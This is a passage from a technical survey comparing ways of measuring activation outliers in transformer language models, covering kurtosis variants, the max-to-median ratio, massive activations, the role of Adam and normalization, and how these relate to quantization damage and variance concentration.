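Kaul and colleagues show that kurtosis should grow in proportion to width if the largest activation is about as large as the width, and they expect outliers to become a bigger problem in larger models. But for tokens after the first, kurtosis stays at 15–18% of the width, so it rises only because wider models have a higher limit on kurtosis. The largest activation grew by a factor of 26, but readers couldn't tell that from the kurtosis figures alone.

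### Three sets of values

Kaul and colleagues compute kurtosis across dimensions, separately for each token and layer. He and colleagues first reduce each dimension to its root mean square over $n$ tokens:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_{t,j}^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

The two versions have different baselines. If all dimensions behave alike, every $s_j$ is about the same, so He and colleagues' score is about 1. Kaul and colleagues' score is 3 if the values are also normally distributed. A score of 3 therefore means no outliers in Kaul and colleagues' version, but in He and colleagues' version, at width 768, it could mean that one dimension holds about 5% of the squared magnitude, 40 times an equal share.

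He and colleagues' version detects dimensions with a large mean square over all tokens, while the per-token version detects tokens that a few values dominate, whether or not those values are in the same dimensions each time. In a model of width 4,096 where every token has a single value of 40 among ordinary ones, both versions give about 324 if the 40 is always in the same dimension. If the 40 moves to a random dimension at each token, the per-token score is still about 324, but He and colleagues' score drops to about 1.

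A rare spike raises He and colleagues' score much more than the average per-token score. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 in one dimension and all other values are ordinary, the mean square of that dimension is about 1,000 times the usual level. He and colleagues' score then rises from 1 to about 160, while the average per-token score rises only from 3 to about 7. This is a good reason to report the first token separately, as Kaul and colleagues do.

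Neither version distinguishes a dimension that stays at 40 from one that switches between −40 and 40. Subtracting $\mu$ in the per-token formula doesn't help, because $\mu$ is the mean over one token's dimensions, not the mean of one dimension over tokens.

A third version computes kurtosis over all the tokens within one dimension. If the dimension spikes at only one of $T$ tokens, its kurtosis is close to $T$. But a dimension that stays near 40 with normally distributed variation has a kurtosis of 3, the same as an ordinary dimension, and one that switches between −40 and 40 has a kurtosis of 1. This version therefore detects spikes but misses dimensions that are consistently large. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that the outlier channels it examined differed from ordinary ones by a shift in their values, not by a wider spread, and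 a pure shift doesn't change kurtosis.

Within-dimension kurtosis seems to be rare in research on outliers. The closest case may be *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), which compares "channel-level" activation kurtosis after fine-tuning with each of two optimizers but doesn't specify exactly which values enter each score. Within-dimension kurtosis would give every dimension its own score, but the paper reports only averages over layers.

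### The max-to-median ratio

He and colleagues' other measure divides the largest magnitude at each token by the median magnitude at that token, and usually averages the result over tokens:

$$\mathrm{MMR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{\max_j |h_{t,j}|}{\mathrm{median}_j\,|h_{t,j}|}$$

Normally distributed values at width 768 give a max-to-median ratio of about 5. The ratio has no upper limit, and for the same median, a maximum of 10,000 gives a ratio ten times as high as a maximum of 1,000. The ratio stays the same if five more dimensions become as large as the largest one. If kurtosis drops while the ratio is unchanged, several dimensions could now dominate instead of one.

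Averaging the max-to-median ratio over tokens with a mean makes it sensitive to spikes. If one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 13,000, it adds 13 to the mean but nothing to the median over tokens, which He and colleagues mention as an alternative. In their models, kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio are highly correlated.

### Smaller outliers, but of which kind?

A reader can't tell from a layer's lower kurtosis which dimension changed or how. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, therefore uses structural measures alongside kurtosis. One, the max-to-median ratio, averages each dimension's magnitude over tokens and divides the largest average by the median average. Another, start-token concentration, compares the leading dimension's magnitude at the first token with its magnitude over all tokens.

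Vemula trained models of 290 million parameters to a similar loss. In the standard model, the max-to-median ratio was 28.3. Normalizing the queries and keys in attention lowered it to 6.8, and splitting the residual stream into a scratch stream and a separate output stream lowered it to 7.0 in the output stream. Although these ratios were similar, the two changes had opposite effects at the first token. With normalized queries and keys, the leading dimension was only 0.13 times as large there as at other tokens, while in the split model it was 3.36 times as large. In the standard model it was 1.01 times as large, so that model didn't show the first-token spike that Vemula describes as typical of massive activations.

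Ablation can help show whether a large dimension is constant or varies across tokens, which the score does not measure. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) plots residual-stream kurtosis against the damage from 4-bit quantization, and also edits the dominant channel. In a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, deleting the channel at the input to attention raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70. Replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. The model depended far more on the channel's average value than on its variation across tokens, which suggests that the dimension is large and constant.

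Kaliaperumal compares kurtosis with variance across the layers of a fine-tuned BERT-base, using 64 validation samples.

| Layer | Kurtosis | Mean variance per dimension | Squared activation in top 1% of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 9 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 1 | 14 | 0.32 | 21% |
| 2 | 41 | 0.38 | 29% |
| 4 | 73 | 0.46 | 37% |
| 10 | 135 | 0.55 | 49% |
| 11 | 271 | 0.58 | 55% |

Kurtosis rises thirtyfold while mean variance only about doubles, which would be consistent with a few channels receiving most of the added variance. If variance is distributed across channels roughly as squared activation is, the average variance grows from about 3.8 to 32 in the top 1% of channels, but only from 0.21 to 0.26 in the other 99%. Kaliaperumal attributes the growth to residual connections accumulating values. That is doubtful for BERT, because LayerNorm resets the size of each token's activation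 vector after every block, and only the learned gains and biases can then change it.

Kaliaperumal doesn't specify which values enter the kurtosis, and the reported figures aren't enough to work it out. If the kurtosis were calculated across the 768 dimensions of each token, and a single dimension always held the whole 55% at layer 11, it would be about 233. The reported value is 271, so either the share varies between tokens or Kaliaperumal pooled the values in some other way.

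### Testing whether the axes are special

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used per-token kurtosis to investigate why large values line up with single coordinates. Every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through a full matrix, so a rotated set of axes should work equally well. If a model's features lay in random directions, the entries of each token's vector would look like draws from a normal distribution, with a kurtosis of 3. A higher kurtosis therefore implies that the axes are special, or "privileged". Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes aren't privileged.

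The model had 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once in about 131,000 tokens. Kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3.

They then tested whether LayerNorm was the cause, since it treats coordinates separately. They replaced it with a version that has one gain for the whole vector and doesn't subtract the mean. The model performed equally well, and its kurtosis was at least as high. They also tested rounding, since low-precision arithmetic might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. When they rotated the trained model's weights, the loss changed by much less than it does between random seeds.

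Finally, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both matched the ordinary model's loss and had a kurtosis of about 3 in the residual stream. But when the shared-rotation model's activations were rotated into the blocks' coordinates, their tails were as heavy as the ordinary model's. With independent rotations, only small traces of the heavy tails remained. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers together establish the outliers because they share a set of axes. They suspected Adam, the strongest remaining influence that depends on the axes, but did not claim to have proved it was the cause.

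### What a rotation removes

The main limit of kurtosis as a test is that it can miss an outlier direction that doesn't line up with any coordinate. The residual stream of the shared-rotation model had a kurtosis of 3, even though it still contained such an outlier and carried the same information that looked heavy-tailed inside the blocks.

As with the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, a rotation leaves the model's output unchanged if the matrices that read the residual stream reverse the rotation. In the earlier example with one value of 1,000 at width 4,096, a random rotation preserves the vector's length of about 1,002 and the cosine similarities between tokens. However, a typical coordinate is about 16 after the rotation, and the kurtosis falls from about 4,063 to 3.

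An identity from He and colleagues shows where the kurtosis goes. If the mean square is 1 and all tokens have the same length, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Kurt} + \frac{1}{n^2 d}\sum_{i \ne j}\Big(\sum_t h_{t,i}\,h_{t,j}\Big)^2 = d \cdot \overline{\cos^2}$$

where $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens. The middle term measures how strongly different dimensions move together. Rotation can't change the right-hand side, so any kurtosis it removes reappears as correlation between dimensions.

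The identity also means that when token vectors have similar lengths, He and colleagues' kurtosis can be very high only if the vectors resemble each other. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they found that the layer with the highest kurtosis, above 1,000 at its peak, also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity above 0.8. They suggest that poor separation between tokens encourages outliers, but admit that the argument isn't rigorous because greater similarity could raise the correlation term instead of kurtosis.

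If outliers vanish after rotation without any loss in performance, this shows that the dominant direction doesn't have to lie along an axis. The rotated model still has that direction and can use it as before. Later work sometimes draws a stronger conclusion than rotation supports. *S2D* (2026), for example, cites such a result as confirmation that outliers are not functionally necessary.

### The case against Adam

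Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square, and changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Each weight therefore has its own step size. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights. If one applies a rotation $R$ to the weights $\theta$, the gradient $g$ rotates with them, and the SGD step gives $R\theta - \eta Rg = R(\theta - \eta g)$. Training in rotated coordinates produces the same model, only rotated. Adam lacks this property because it divides coordinate by coordinate.

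A later experiment trained the same 12-million-parameter model on short children's stories using either Adam or SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* cites this result as evidence that outlier magnitudes are a preventable effect of the optimizer.

The experiment is strong evidence that Adam aligns outliers with the coordinate axes, at least in a small model, but weaker evidence about whether outliers exist under SGD. If the initial weights have no preferred direction, SGD doesn't favor any coordinate in the residual stream. A dominant direction could still form, but it would lie at a random angle, and kurtosis would be about 3 whether or not it formed. Measuring the variance along principal directions would show whether such a direction exists.

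Kaul and colleagues changed the optimizer and the attention function separately. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. With ordinary softmax, a head's attention weights must add up to 1, and a head with no relevant token to attend to tends to put them on the first token. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so all of a head's weights can be close to zero. The last column of the table gives the share of queries, across all heads, that attend most to the first token.

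| Model | Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens | Largest activation, first token | First token gets most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 130M | None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 7,018 | 52.7% |
| | Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 1,134 | 2.4% |
| | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 4,285 | 42.4% |
| | Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 318 | 1.9% |
| Llama2 130M | None | 435.0 | 170.0 | 4,623 | 10.5% |
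| | Softmax-1 | 208.2 | 181.2 | 1,340 | 1.6% |
| | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 | 4,686 | 10.3% |
| | Both | 4.2 | 6.9 | 161 | 1.7% |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 nearly ended the first token's dominance in attention and cut that token's kurtosis by two thirds, but had no effect on later tokens. OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis of later tokens by 86% but left most of the first token's kurtosis and attention in place. Only the two changes together brought kurtosis down for all tokens. The first token's kurtosis clearly depends on the attention function, although Kaul and colleagues describe the attention pattern and the outliers as unrelated.

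The Llama2 results fit the Adam explanation less well. OrthoAdam alone changed hardly anything, but adding it to softmax-1 lowered kurtosis at later tokens from 181 to 7.

Their ablations on GPT-2 130M, with shorter training, suggest that changing the optimizer isn't enough if attention still favours the first token or the normalization gains still differ between dimensions. With softmax-1 and one gain for the whole vector, kurtosis was 140 under Adam, 70.5 under RMSProp (which also scales each weight's update separately), 5.0 under SGD with momentum, 3.2 under SGD without it and 3.0 under OrthoAdam. But OrthoAdam gave 323 with ordinary softmax, 381 with a separate RMSNorm gain for each dimension, and 188 with LayerNorm. Kaul and colleagues tested SGD only with softmax-1 and a single gain, so these runs don't show what SGD does with ordinary softmax or LayerNorm.

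Vectors can also be long when their kurtosis is near 3. In the 350M model with both changes, kurtosis at later tokens fell from 162 to 3.1 and the largest activation from 3,801 to 333. The largest of 1,024 normally distributed values is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero. If the reported maximum is an average over tokens, a typical coordinate is then near 97 and the vector has a length of about 3,100. That is not much below the 3,801 that a single coordinate reached in the original model, so most of the magnitude has spread over the other dimensions instead of disappearing.

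Architecture also affects kurtosis. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a kurtosis below 10 in models with linear attention, which drops the softmax, and peaks above 30 in the softmax model Qwen2.5. If all these models were trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, as is usual, Adam alone doesn't guarantee high kurtosis. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to suspect that residual connections contribute too. A layer that replaces its input with a dense mixture pulls excess kurtosis towards zero, but a residual connection adds the layer's output to its input, so existing outliers are passed on.

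### Training changes that lower kurtosis

He et al. found that the model without learned normalization weights had the highest kurtosis of those they compared, but that removing normalization altogether lowered kurtosis. Their Outlier Protected (OP) block has no normalization before attention or the MLP, and it scales down what each block adds to the residual stream. It also normalizes queries and keys to keep attention from collapsing onto single tokens.

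At 1.2 billion parameters, OP matched the pre-LN model's perplexity of 13.9, and its kurtosis never rose much above 20. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged over layers passed 600 in the pre-norm model and stayed below 10 with OP. Raising Adam's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, which evens out the step sizes, also kept the pre-norm model's kurtosis below 10 but made training much slower.

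They also trained 125-million-parameter OPT models and quantized the weights and activations to 8 bits. The comparison includes gated attention from *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), which makes it easier for an attention head to add nothing. It also includes SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates and updates the rotation during training. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row returns $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$. The numbers in brackets are the rise in perplexity after quantization.

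| Training setup | Pre-LN | Gated attention | OP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.6 (+47.4) | 4.5 (+0.6) | 3.6 (+0.4) |
| No dropout | 46.7 (+90.4) | 28.8 (+3.6) | 7.1 (+0.6) |
| Learning rate 0.0004 → 0.001 | 61.4 (+43.6) | 28.8 (+2.1) | 12.0 (+0.6) |
| Adam $\epsilon$ $10^{-8}$ → $10^{-5}$ | 43.6 (+201.0) | 16.0 (+0.8) | 6.0 (+0.7) |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 (+1.6) | 16.7 (+1.0) | 1.2 (+0.2) |

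SOAP reduced the pre-LN model's kurtosis from 43.6 to 5.1 with the normalization layers still in place, and OP kept kurtosis at 12 or below even with Adam. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from combining pre-norm layers with an optimizer that uses separate step sizes for each parameter, so changing either one can prevent them. This explanation fits Kaul et al.'s ablations better than blaming Adam alone does.

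### Kurtosis as a predictor of quantization damage

He and colleagues say that kurtosis correlates strongly with quantization error. Across the whole table that holds, since the four models with the largest errors all have a kurtosis above 25. Within the groups it mostly fails. Among the pre-LN models trained with AdamW, the one with the highest kurtosis lost the least. The default pre-LN model, at 25.6, lost 47 points, while a gated model at 28.8 lost less than 4. (The pre-LN errors are also noisy, with standard deviations of up to 88 over three runs.)

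Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, found no useful relation between these measures and accuracy after quantization. They trained models with six optimizers to the same loss, so that accuracy before quantization was about equal, and then reduced weights and activations to 4 bits. Shampoo, an optimizer related to SOAP, produced the highest max-to-median ratios, and Muon produced the lowest. But at 760 million parameters, Shampoo's model reached 59.3% accuracy after quantization, AdamW's 59.2%, Muon's 50.0% and SOAP's 46.2%. Using kurtosis instead of the ratio did not change the conclusion. Vlassis and colleagues explain that such measures describe the error in one layer and don't capture how errors grow or shrink through the network.

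SOAP was therefore the best choice in one study and the worst in the other. The studies differ in architecture and bit width, but where each team measured outliers may matter as much. Vlassis et al. computed both measures on the output of the last block. He et al. found that extreme outliers rarely occur in the final layers, and that the inputs to the last matrix have similar kurtosis in pre-norm and OP models, even though the two differ enormously under quantization. A score measured there is probably a poor guide to quantization damage in other parts of the model.

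Other studies measure the kurtosis of weights, which is yet another quantity. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) tracked 16 checkpoints of one training run. The excess kurtosis of the weights rose from 1.2 to 27.9 and then fell, and 4-bit performance collapsed as it fell. The paper concludes that this definitively rules out Park and colleagues' proposal that Adam accumulates outliers. But that proposal concerns activations, and weight kurtosis is a poor proxy for activation kurtosis. In *Advancing Model Refinement*, models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon had almost identical weight distributions but different activation kurtosis.

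## The same activations under every definition

Few papers apply more than one rule to the same model, so their results seldom show when two rules pick out different dimensions. The rules are easier to compare on an invented hidden state, because its means and variances are known in advance.

### An invented hidden state

The table has 1,000 rows, one for each token of a single text, and 1,000 columns. Ordinary values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three columns differ from the rest:

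- Dimension A is 2,000 at the first token and ordinary at the other 999.
- Dimension B is around 20 at every token, with a standard deviation of 1.
- Dimension C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8.

Dimension A has a spike, B is consistently large and C has high variance. A has a mean square of about 4,001, with 2,000²/1,000 = 4,000 from the spike and about 1 from its ordinary values. The mean square is 401 for B, 64 for C and 1 for an ordinary dimension.

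### What each rule selects

The table assumes the three columns look the same in every layer, so that the layer condition for outlier features holds. It omits rules based on LayerNorm weights because activations alone don't determine those weights.

| Rule | Cutoff in this example | All 1,000 tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature | 6.0 at 6% of tokens | B, C | B, C |
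| Massive activation | 675 (1,000 times the median) | A | None |
| 1,000 times the mean magnitude | About 825 | A | None |
| Cosine contribution | None; largest share | B | B |
| 5 times the average variance | 25.3, or 5.3 without the first token | A, C | C |
| Median in the top 1% of magnitudes | About 2.6 | B | B |

Dimension C reaches a magnitude of 6.0 at 45% of tokens, because 6.0 is only 0.75 standard deviations from zero. Dimension A reaches that magnitude at 0.1% of tokens, far below the required 6%. The looser rule in Dettmers and colleagues' quantization algorithm requires only one value that large, so it would set aside A as well.

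The median magnitude in the whole table is 0.67, and the spike in A is about 3,000 times that. The largest values in B and C are around 23 and 27, both no more than about 40 times the median.

Cosine similarity also depends on the lengths of the vectors. An ordinary token has a squared length of about 1,463, of which B supplies about 400, so two random tokens have an average cosine of about 0.27, nearly all of it from B. A makes up almost the entire vector at the first token, but that is only one token in 1,000. After each vector is scaled to length 1, A has a mean of only 0.001 and a score of 0.000001.

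C produces most of the differences in similarity between pairs, although B produces the average similarity. If we ignore differences in vector length, the formula $2\mu^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$ shows that C contributes 4,096 to the variance of the inner product, compared with 801 from B and 998 from the other 998 dimensions combined. Removing B, the dimension with the largest cosine share, would therefore leave most of the variance in place.

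The variance rule selects A and C, which have little else in common. A has a variance of 3,997 and C has 64, while the average variance is 5.06. Without the first of the 1,000 tokens, the variance of A drops to 1 and the average to 1.06, so the rule selects only C.

Macocco and colleagues' top-1% rule selects only B if it uses the median of signed values, because C's median is then zero. If it uses the median of magnitudes, C's median is 5.4 and C qualifies too. Raman and colleagues' rule selects nothing. B's mean is high enough, but its standard deviation of 1 exceeds the limit of 1/3.

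The scores without a cutoff change by very different amounts when the first token is dropped:

| Score | All 1,000 tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of root mean squares | About 540 | About 78 |
| Kurtosis per token, averaged | About 83 | About 82 |
| Max-to-median ratio, averaged | About 33 | About 30 |

Excluding the first token also changes which dimension dominates the kurtosis of root mean squares. A accounts for 99% of the sum of fourth powers in the numerator when all tokens are included, while B accounts for 97% when the first token is excluded. Two papers could therefore both report high kurtosis, one because of a spike and the other because of a constant dimension.

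### How small a spike can be and still have high variance

A value of $x$ at one token out of $T$ adds about $x^2/T$ to the variance of its dimension. The largest activation that Sun and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B is 2,622. If it occurs once in 4,096 tokens, it adds 2,622²/4,096, or about 1,700. Ordinary dimensions in that model have a variance of about 0.09, so that one activation gives its dimension roughly 19,000 times the usual variance, even though the dimension's other 4,095 values may be unremarkable.

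Much smaller spikes would also pass the variance rule. If $\sigma$ is the ordinary standard deviation, one value of about $2\sigma\sqrt{T}$ in $T$ tokens raises the variance to five times the average. For LLaMA2-7B and 4,096 tokens, that value is only 38, while the massive-activation rule requires about 200. The variance rule is the more sensitive of the two when the variance is computed over fewer than about 114,000 tokens. The name "high-variance dimension" is therefore odd, because it suggests a dimension that varies throughout the text.

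The result also depends on text length. Splitting the same material into 128-token passages produces 32 times as many first tokens, so the spike adds about 54,000 to the variance instead of 1,700, even though the model and the size of the spike are unchanged.

Rudman and colleagues applied their rule to sentence vectors. If each vector is an average over the sentence's tokens, it can include a first-token spike. Even a constant spike would then make the dimension vary with sentence length. A spike of 2,000, for example, would add 100 to the average for a 20-token sentence and 50 to the average for a 40-token sentence.

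### One token and most of the variance

In the invented example, dimension A has 79% of the total variance. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the data vary most, so it would find one direction that explains most of the variance in the hidden state. Without the first token, the largest direction is C, with 6% of the variance.

Real models show the same concentration. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the principal components needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance in each layer. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components were enough even for 95%, and the number rose again only in the last layers. BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 showed a gradual decline instead. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives a precise figure for GPT-2, where two of 768 directions hold 90% of the variance after block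 3. (Those directions are not enough to run the model. Keeping the top eight in blocks 3 to 8 preserves about 95% of the variance but raises perplexity from 47 to 3,441.)

Li and Subramani link the collapse to outlier dimensions. The largest activation in the middle layers was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they tested.

But Sun and colleagues did find massive activations in Llama 3. Sampling probably explains the discrepancy. Li and Subramani recorded activations only at the words they wanted to study. Llama 3 and Gemma normally place a special start marker before the first word, and the sample would not include a spike on that marker. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia normally use no such marker, so the first word is also the first token. OLMo-2 doesn't add one either, but Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. The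 split between the decoder models may therefore reflect which tokens were sampled as much as how the models organize their hidden states.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the share of variance along the first principal component in the middle layer of ten models and found values between 70% and 99.9%. Leaving out the first token position lowered the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so whatever dominates the variance in that model is not confined to the first token.

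The dominance of one direction follows from simple geometry. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $\theta_i$ the angle between it and token $i$. Projecting every token onto the direction of $x_0$ gives a lower bound on the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the hidden state:

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \|x_0\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

The squared singular values add up to the sum of the tokens' squared lengths. If the first token has most of that total, one direction must have most of it too. In the invented example, the first token has 4.0 million out of 5.46 million, so one direction has at least 73% of the total. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a theorem of this kind and reports that the bounds become nearly exact in the middle layers, where massive activations appear. The theorem doesn't subtract the mean from the vectors, so a constant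 dimension such as B could also dominate a singular value, although it could not dominate the variance.

Delisle and Tan show that this can distort a measurement. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned directions, and scored them by the share of variance they explain. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33.0% unexplained outside the first principal component. If an autoencoder rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly and that direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance, the overall score understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. The factor would be nearly 5 for dimension A, which has 79% of the variance, and was about 890 for the Qwen autoencoders.

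### Before and after normalization

The invented hidden state is a residual sum. The inputs that Dettmers and colleagues measured have usually been normalized first, and normalization changes which dimensions stand out.

At the first token, the root mean square of the vector is about 63. RMSNorm without learned gains divides by this number, so A falls from 2,000 to 31.6, the highest value possible at width 1,000, and B falls from 20 to 0.3. At ordinary tokens, the root mean square is about 1.2, so B is still about 16.5 after normalization.

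| Measure, all tokens included | Residual sum | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature rule | B, C | B, C |
| Massive activation rule | A | None |
| Variance rule | A, C | C |
| Variance of A | 3,997 | About 1.7 |
| Kurtosis of root mean squares | About 540 | About 78 |

Normalizing has almost the same effect on the variance rule and kurtosis as dropping the first token. It gives every token's vector the same length, so one very long vector can no longer dominate an average over 1,000 tokens. Learned gains could change these results because they rescale each dimension separately.

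The spike still dominates the first token's vector after normalization. A makes up nearly the whole vector, and everything else has shrunk almost to zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that normalization in Llama and Qwen models turns tokens with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant vectors. Further inside the attention block, the same tokens can be unusually small. Su and colleagues found that the tokens that attract the most attention have exceptionally short query, key and value vectors. The same token may therefore count as an outlier in one study because its residual sum is unusually large, and in another because its key is unusually small.

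### Published tests of overlap

Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison between two definitions. They counted a dimension in LLaMA2-7B or 13B as an outlier feature if it passed the 6.0 rule in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which was in a dimension with massive activations.

The test probably used a different table of activations from the one the 6.0 rule was made for. Sun and colleagues state that they study the residual sum unless they specify otherwise, and they name no other activations for this test. The counts of 10 and 25 are therefore for large dimensions in the residual sum, and they aren't directly comparable with the six or seven outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues found in mostly normalized inputs.

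The size of the difference can be estimated for LLaMA2-7B from the activations that Sun and colleagues tabulate for a short sentence of about ten tokens. The hundredth-largest value is 10.6, but the top 1%, about 400 values, begins at only 1.1. This would fit ten dimensions that are large at each of ten tokens. If an ordinary token has ten values near 10 and its other values are of ordinary size, its root mean square is about 0.6. Normalization would then turn a value of 3.5 in the residual sum into 6.0, before the learned gain. More dimensions might qualify after normalization, or fewer if the gains are small.

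The choice of table is less likely to explain the lack of overlap in LLaMA2-7B. Massive activations occur at no more than two tokens in that model, or 0.05% of a 4,096-token sequence, and normalization does not change their number. A dimension with massive activations would also need large values at many other tokens to count as an outlier feature.

LLaMA2-13B is less clear because one of its two massive-activation dimensions, 2100, also has an outlier LayerNorm weight. Sun and colleagues note this, citing earlier work on the model's weights. The weight affects the normalized values but not the residual sum, so dimension 2100 could pass the 6.0 rule in one table and fail it in the other. Either way, dimension 2100 is a published case of a weight-based outlier coinciding with a massive activation.

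The choice of models also makes a negative result more likely. In Mixtral-8x7B, by contrast, massive activations also occur at punctuation and some function words, which together make up well over 6% of ordinary English text. Sun and colleagues note that in long inputs the affected tokens are mostly near the beginning. Mixtral might therefore still fail the 6% condition, but the two definitions don't guarantee that it would.

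In the other direct comparison, Macocco and colleagues applied An and colleagues' rule to the last layer and found no massive activations. Massive activations usually fade before the last layer, so this mostly confirms that they and outlier dimensions appear in different layers. It doesn't show that they appear in different dimensions, which would require checking whether the last layer's outlier dimensions have massive activations in the middle layers.

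Macocco and colleagues' comparison between layers can't fill this gap. It shows that most last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, but it uses the same median rule at every layer. Their samples never include the first token, so the rule would miss A in every layer of the invented example. They have good reasons to treat the phenomena as different, including differences in the number of dimensions and the tokens affected, but the dimensions could still overlap.

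### Rogue dimensions and spikes in GPT-2

GPT-2 is the natural model for comparing rogue dimensions with massive activations, since both have been studied in it. Timkey and van Schijndel list the shares of its top three rogue dimensions in every layer, but their tables rank the dimensions without giving index numbers, so we can only judge whether the two groups coincide by how the dimensions behave.

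Timkey and van Schijndel's plots of the highest-variance dimension in each layer often show separate clusters of values for position 0 or for full stops. The pattern tends to stay in the same dimension from layer to layer. They also compared tokens at position 0 with each other and found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, compared with 0.623 for tokens at other positions.

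A constant spike would produce this similarity. In the invented example, the first tokens of two different texts would have a cosine above 0.999, because A makes up nearly all of both vectors, while two ordinary tokens have a cosine of 0.27. The same similarity is weaker evidence of a spike in RoBERTa, because its inputs normally begin with the same marker, so their vectors at position 0 would be alike even without a spike.

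Sun and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models whose massive activations occur only at the first token, and they cite values of up to 3,000 that Timkey and van Schijndel found in its penultimate layer. If a dimension had one value of 3,000 in each 128-token input, its variance would be about 70,000. The highest-variance dimensions in GPT-2's middle layers are therefore very probably massive-activation dimensions, which is consistent with their strong effect on Euclidean distances. In the invented example, A accounts for 79% of the average squared distance between tokens.

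The same explanation doesn't work for the dimensions with the largest cosine shares. In layer 8, the top dimension contributes 0.173 of the average similarity of 0.461, or 37.6%. After scaling each vector to length 1, the dimension's mean must therefore have a magnitude of about 0.42, the square root of 0.173. A spike at one token in 128 could add at most 0.008 to that mean, so the dimension must be large at ordinary tokens too.

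The same dimension could still be large everywhere and also have a spike. Kaul and colleagues found this combination in GPT2-Medium. If the smaller GPT-2 behaves the same way, some of its rogue dimensions may well also contain massive activations. Ranking the dimensions of a single layer by cosine share, by variance and by largest single value would show whether they do.

### Measurements that separate the patterns

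The example can also include a mixed dimension, D, whose activation is around 20 at ordinary tokens, with a standard deviation of 1, and 2,000 at the first token. The table gives each dimension's mean, variance and the share of tokens at which its magnitude is at least 6.0.

| Dimension | Tokens | Mean | Variance | Share at 6.0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (spike) | All | 2 | 3,997 | 0.1% |
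| | Without the first | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| B (constant) | All | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| | Without the first | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| C (high variance) | All | 0 | 64 | 45% |
| | Without the first | 0 | 64 | 45% |
| D (constant with a spike) | All | 22 | 3,917 | 100% |
| | Without the first | 20 | 1 | 100% |

D looks like A when judged by variance alone, and like B when judged by the share of large values. Comparing its figures with and without the first token shows that it combines both patterns. The mean and variance over ordinary tokens distinguish B, whose values are far from zero but steady, from C, whose values are centred on zero and vary widely.

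The share needs a threshold suited to the model, such as a multiple of the ordinary standard deviation at the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, where that standard deviation is about 0.3, a cutoff of 6.0 would be about twenty standard deviations.

Leaving out only the first token isn't always enough, as Qwen-2.5-7B shows. In LLaMA2-7B, the third-largest activation in the tabulated hidden state is 802, probably at a full stop or newline. If it occurred at just one token in 4,096, it would still add about 157 to the variance of its dimension, more than 1,000 times the usual variance. One remedy is to find every token with a massive activation and repeat the measurements without them. Another is to plot each suspicious dimension's values by position, so that a few extreme tokens are visible wherever they occur.

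## Why two studies disagree about outlier dimensions and frequent words

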